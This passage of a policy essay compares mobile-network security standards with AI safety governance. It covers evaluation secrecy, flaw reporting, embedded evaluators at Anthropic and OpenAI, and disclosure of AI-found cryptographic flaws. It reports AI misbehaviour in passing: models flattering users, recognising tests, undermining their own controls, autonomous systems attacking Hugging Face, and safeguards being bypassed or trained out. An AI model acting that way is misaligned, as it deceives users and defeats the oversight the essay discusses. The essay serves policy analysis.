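Two cryptographers found a flaw in COMP128 within a day of getting hold of it, after operators had relied on it for years. Because TEA1 was confidential, the people using it didn't know for about three decades that its key was short. A small group of reviewers, however competent, misses things that a larger one finds, and a reviewer with a stake in the result may keep quiet.

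Outside review of AI companies' safety arguments has begun to have the predicted effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that addresses the danger of AI models automating AI research. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public text accordingly.

Kerckhoffs's rule, that only the key should need to be secret, helps identify which confidential information needs to stay confidential. A model's weights resemble a key, because a thief who copies them has the model. Losing weights is worse than losing a key, because issuing new ones does not make the stolen ones useless. Some test results are also dangerous in themselves, such as a record of a model giving correct advice on making a biological weapon. Most of the rest is method, which the rule suggests need not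 be secret. The division in this table is an inference from the mobile record, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Material | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a test works, the number of attempts, the pass mark | Everyone | Outsiders can find mistakes in it |
| Known limits of a product | Its customers at least | TEA1's users could not protect themselves |
| Questions in a hidden test | Vetted assessors, then everyone once the test is retired | Developers could train a model to pass |
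| Results that would help someone cause mass harm | Vetted assessors and governments | The result is the hazard |
| Model weights, unless the developer chooses to release them | As few people as possible | Nobody can recall a copy |

Companies offer two reasons for secrecy, which differ in weight because one protects the public and the other protects the company. Anthropic said in its October update that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The two reasons can be hard to tell apart. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing those passages protects Anthropic commercially, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing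 too fast could also want them removed.

Kerckhoffs's rule also depends on a good design staying secure after publication, and nobody has yet built a model whose safeguards reliably do so. An attacker who knows which requests a filter blocks can practise against a copy of it until a request gets through. Publishing how a safeguard works may therefore help attackers more than publishing a cipher does. This is a good reason to keep some details of safeguards confidential, but not the evidence of how well they work. A customer can be told that a test team got past a filter in three attempts out of ten without being told the method.

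### Prediction 4: old versions stay in use

Operators kept the GSM cipher A5/1 because phones needed it, and phone makers kept supporting A5/2 for the operators that needed it. How far AI standards will have the same compatibility problem depends on where a model runs.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can change it for everyone at once, whereas no mobile operator could have removed A5/2 from phones that way. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Even powerful customers can lose access. Citing an official, Defense One (2026) reported in June that the National Security Agency's red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.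 Their authority to use the model had come through Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic had expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Users of AI models also want to keep old versions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Businesses that have built software around one model also dislike sudden changes. Unlike with mobile networks, one company can decide to retire an old version, and it knows exactly who still uses it.

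Downloadable weights are more like phones, and in some ways worse. Anyone who has the file can keep running it, so a developer that corrects a flaw can only publish a new file and hope people switch. Users can also train the safeguards out of their own copy. A phone with A5/2 eventually breaks or loses its network, but a file lasts as long as somebody stores it. An attacker can choose the version with the weakest protection, much as a false base station could choose the weakest cipher. The A5/2 case therefore suggests that a standard for downloadable models has to apply nearly all its requirements before release. The EU's rules do not yet reflect this.

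Old models also lose their appeal faster than old phones, because better ones keep appearing, often free. That limits the problem for ordinary users. It helps much less against misuse, because a model that can give dangerous help can still do so after better models appear, and running it gets cheaper. But downloadable weights also let any researcher examine a model without permission, as public specifications did for 3G.

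### Prediction 5: rules without conformance tests are ignored

Phones still contained GEA-1 years after 3GPP banned it, because no laboratory checked for it. There is little evidence on AI so far, because most of the rules are new, but it suggests similar gaps in checking. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing a model. OpenAI promised employee-like access without defining it in a way that anyone could check, and two months later its programme gave assessors narrower access. China sets pass marks but lets providers write their own question banks.

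The remedy that follows from this prediction may not work for AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release misses much of the risk. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's autonomous systems in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a final test could not have caught it.

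It points to other limits too. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, unlike a phone in a certification laboratory.

A model that passes a poor test may be more dangerous than an untested one if the certificate makes people trust it. But Apollo Research objects to testing only the finished model, and some of what it wants checked is easy to check repeatedly. For example, whether monitoring covers every internal deployment has a yes or no answer, as does whether a phone contains GEA-1. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable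 tests matter alongside access.

### Reporting a flaw in an AI model

A researcher who finds a flaw in a mobile standard can report it to the GSMA, which has contacts at nearly every company concerned. AI has no single equivalent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while one from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Many AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that these channels existed.

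The gaps matter because some methods of getting round a model's safeguards work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The person reporting a weakness has to contact each company separately. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders cannot see how much they share.

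FLARE-AI, the paper's proposed system, lets a researcher write one report and send it to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets directions to the right authorities and cannot submit the material. For other flaws, the form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter then chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave advice, and several organisations have committed to accepting the reports.

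The team tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The team has not yet shown that companies fix flaws sooner as a result. According to the paper, AI flaw reporting is decades behind software vulnerability reporting. Mobile practice is a closer comparison, since 3GPP had no formal process until 2018.

Unlike the GSMA's scheme, FLARE-AI has no panel of industry experts. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when experts' employers would have to pay for a fix, but it also means that nobody assesses the flaw or sets a common publication date. If one developer fixes its model in a week and another needs three months, publication by the first exposes the second. A body that coordinates dates without judging severity could help, although Longpre and colleagues do not propose one.

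Researchers can also judge a mobile protocol against a security goal and show that it fails. For AI, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They acknowledge that deciding what to report involves choices about acceptable behaviour. Companies may therefore disagree about whether a given behaviour is a flaw or a feature.

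Governments have begun to require reports of incidents, which the GSMA's voluntary scheme never did. Besides the Code of Practice's deadlines, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Duties like these apply only after an incident, so they don't cover weaknesses that researchers find before anyone exploits them, when early warning is most useful. Voluntary channels therefore complement the laws, since a company can meet its legal deadlines and still ignore a warning from an outside researcher.

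### Outsiders inside the company

Mobile researchers could study 3G and 5G from the public specifications. AI companies have no such document to publish, so evaluators need access inside the companies, an arrangement with no close counterpart in the mobile record.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's October update requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out anyone who holds shares in the company.

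Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much redaction can matter. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports no important redactions beyond those it points out.

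OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are narrower than Anthropic's:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.
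- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", OpenAI's messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

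The agreements are better than what ETSI offered in the 1990s. SAGE's evaluators published a conclusion about A5/2 but kept the details within SAGE, so readers could not tell how much was missing, whereas METR's readers can. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to come from internal use. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders who found flaws in TETRA or 5G, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to publish them.

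### A secret shared with one government

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are a current example of restricted disclosure. They say they found the weaknesses separately, and that these lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both aim to move their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

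The official messages were hard to follow. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that on 2 December three federal agencies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA published its own notice calling the findings "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive data. Both could be true if the danger is mainly to information that must stay secret for years. But neither notice named an algorithm, so holders of bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic curves, could not tell whether the news concerned them.

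Coordinated disclosure works best when a few recipients can fix the flaw, but here the fix is to replace cryptography across the internet, which no single recipient can do. Publishing early would give attackers a method long before most systems had changed. The public also got advice it could act on, which TEA1's customers lacked for decades. Moving to NIST's newer standards protects a system regardless of which older algorithm is weak.

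The arrangement still departs from normal practice in two ways that are worrying given the earlier record. The companies gave no date for publishing the details, and the government they told includes an agency that collects other countries' communications. Midnight Blue also kept its TETRA findings private for a long time, but then published the technical details. Companies and agencies in other countries also run the affected systems, and the statement does not mention telling their governments. The Rupture Brief raises the broader worry that where the internet's cryptography fails will be known only to two companies and the officials they consult.

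Anthropic acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, and on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. Neither finding affected a system in use, so publication did no harm and helped other researchers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing its new ones. In the best case, he wrote, people would gain real confidence in the problems that survive.

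The two cases suggest that companies should publish results immediately when nothing in use is affected, and set a publication date when something is. This is an inference, not the companies' stated policy. According to the December statement, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That only works if the people who have to trust them eventually learn the results.

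### Where the comparison fails

Unlike phones and networks, AI models mostly don't need to work together. Every GSM phone needed the same A5, so Europe's operators had to agree on one cipher before any of them could use it. An AI developer that wants stronger protection for its weights can add it without asking a competitor. This weakens the first prediction, because a reluctant member can keep the shared standard weak but can't stop other members from doing more.

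Agent protocols are the main exception. An agent and a tool from different companies must follow the same rules to connect, so an optional security feature in these protocols can stay unused for the same reasons A5/3 did.

The second difference is that hosted models are centrally controlled. A few firms run most of them, and each can correct its own within days. The long delays in the last column of the table come largely from the need to update millions of devices with many owners, a problem hosted models don't have. Those delays are a better guide to downloadable weights and to AI inside cars, medical devices and other products that people replace slowly.

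The most basic problem is that nobody can specify a model's behaviour as 3GPP specifies a protocol. 3GPP can define the message a phone must send in reply to each message it receives, and a program can check that the phone complies. Nobody can write down the right reply to every question a user might ask a model. 3GPP seems to accept this. In a talk that 3GPP (2025) summarised, Juan Montojo of Qualcomm said there were no plans in sight to specify AI models for mobile networks. 3GPP's groups work instead on the controls around a model, such as how an operator monitors its performance, switches it on and off, and manages the data that phones collect for it. They plan to include AI in the 6G specifications from the start. Focusing on the controls around a model could suit AI standards generally, since requirements for them can be exact.

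Rapid change also makes old evidence less useful. A5/1 grew weaker at a fairly predictable rate as computers got faster, and a designer in 1988 could have estimated when 54 bits would stop being enough. AI models' abilities change within months, sometimes in unexpected directions. A test that separates safe from unsafe models this year may be trivial for every model next year or measure an ability that no longer matters. In this respect the mobile record understates the difficulty of setting AI standards, because mobile standards bodies were slow to respond even to threats they could see coming.

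### What people propose instead

Supporters of consensus standards point out that the process brings in people who know how the products work, and that companies tend to follow rules they helped write. Their best evidence is that mobile phones work in almost every country. The ITU also argues that a streamlined set of security solutions would save money and time now lost on duplicated work.

Critics of this approach often want regulators to write the technical rules, which the EU's common specifications would allow. China's thresholds show that a government can produce numbers quickly, and no member can veto a regulator's text. A regulator's specification still needs the same open review as anyone else's, because officials' own interests have repeatedly influenced standards. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's help, and export policy shaped A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1.

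Governments can also act without any specification. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), US officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The administration was still building its framework for testing new models. It acted much faster than any standards body, but it published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell what would have satisfied the officials.

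Expiry dates would address a different weakness, which is that old standards stay in force by default. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a standard usually survives the review unless members act. Under an expiry rule, it would lapse unless members reached consensus to renew it. TEA1 needed an expiry date but never had one. Cryptographers already use a version of this rule, and NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would disallow today's main public-key methods after 2035.

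Applying expiry dates to AI standards is an inference from these cases. One drawback is that companies would lose their presumption of compliance if a harmonised standard expired before its successor was ready. Short expiry dates for tests of behaviour and longer ones for management rules would limit the damage, since a test of whether agents resist hijacking can go out of date in months, while a rule about who signs off a release can last for years.

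Europe has used a code of practice for the most capable models. The European Commission presents this code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Meta's refusal to sign it shows the drawback of writing a voluntary code without every company's agreement, since companies that dislike it can stay out.

A code of practice can also become a standard, as the UK government's code on AI security did at ETSI in about a year. ETSI's members had a finished text to debate from the first meeting, whereas JTC 21's members did not.
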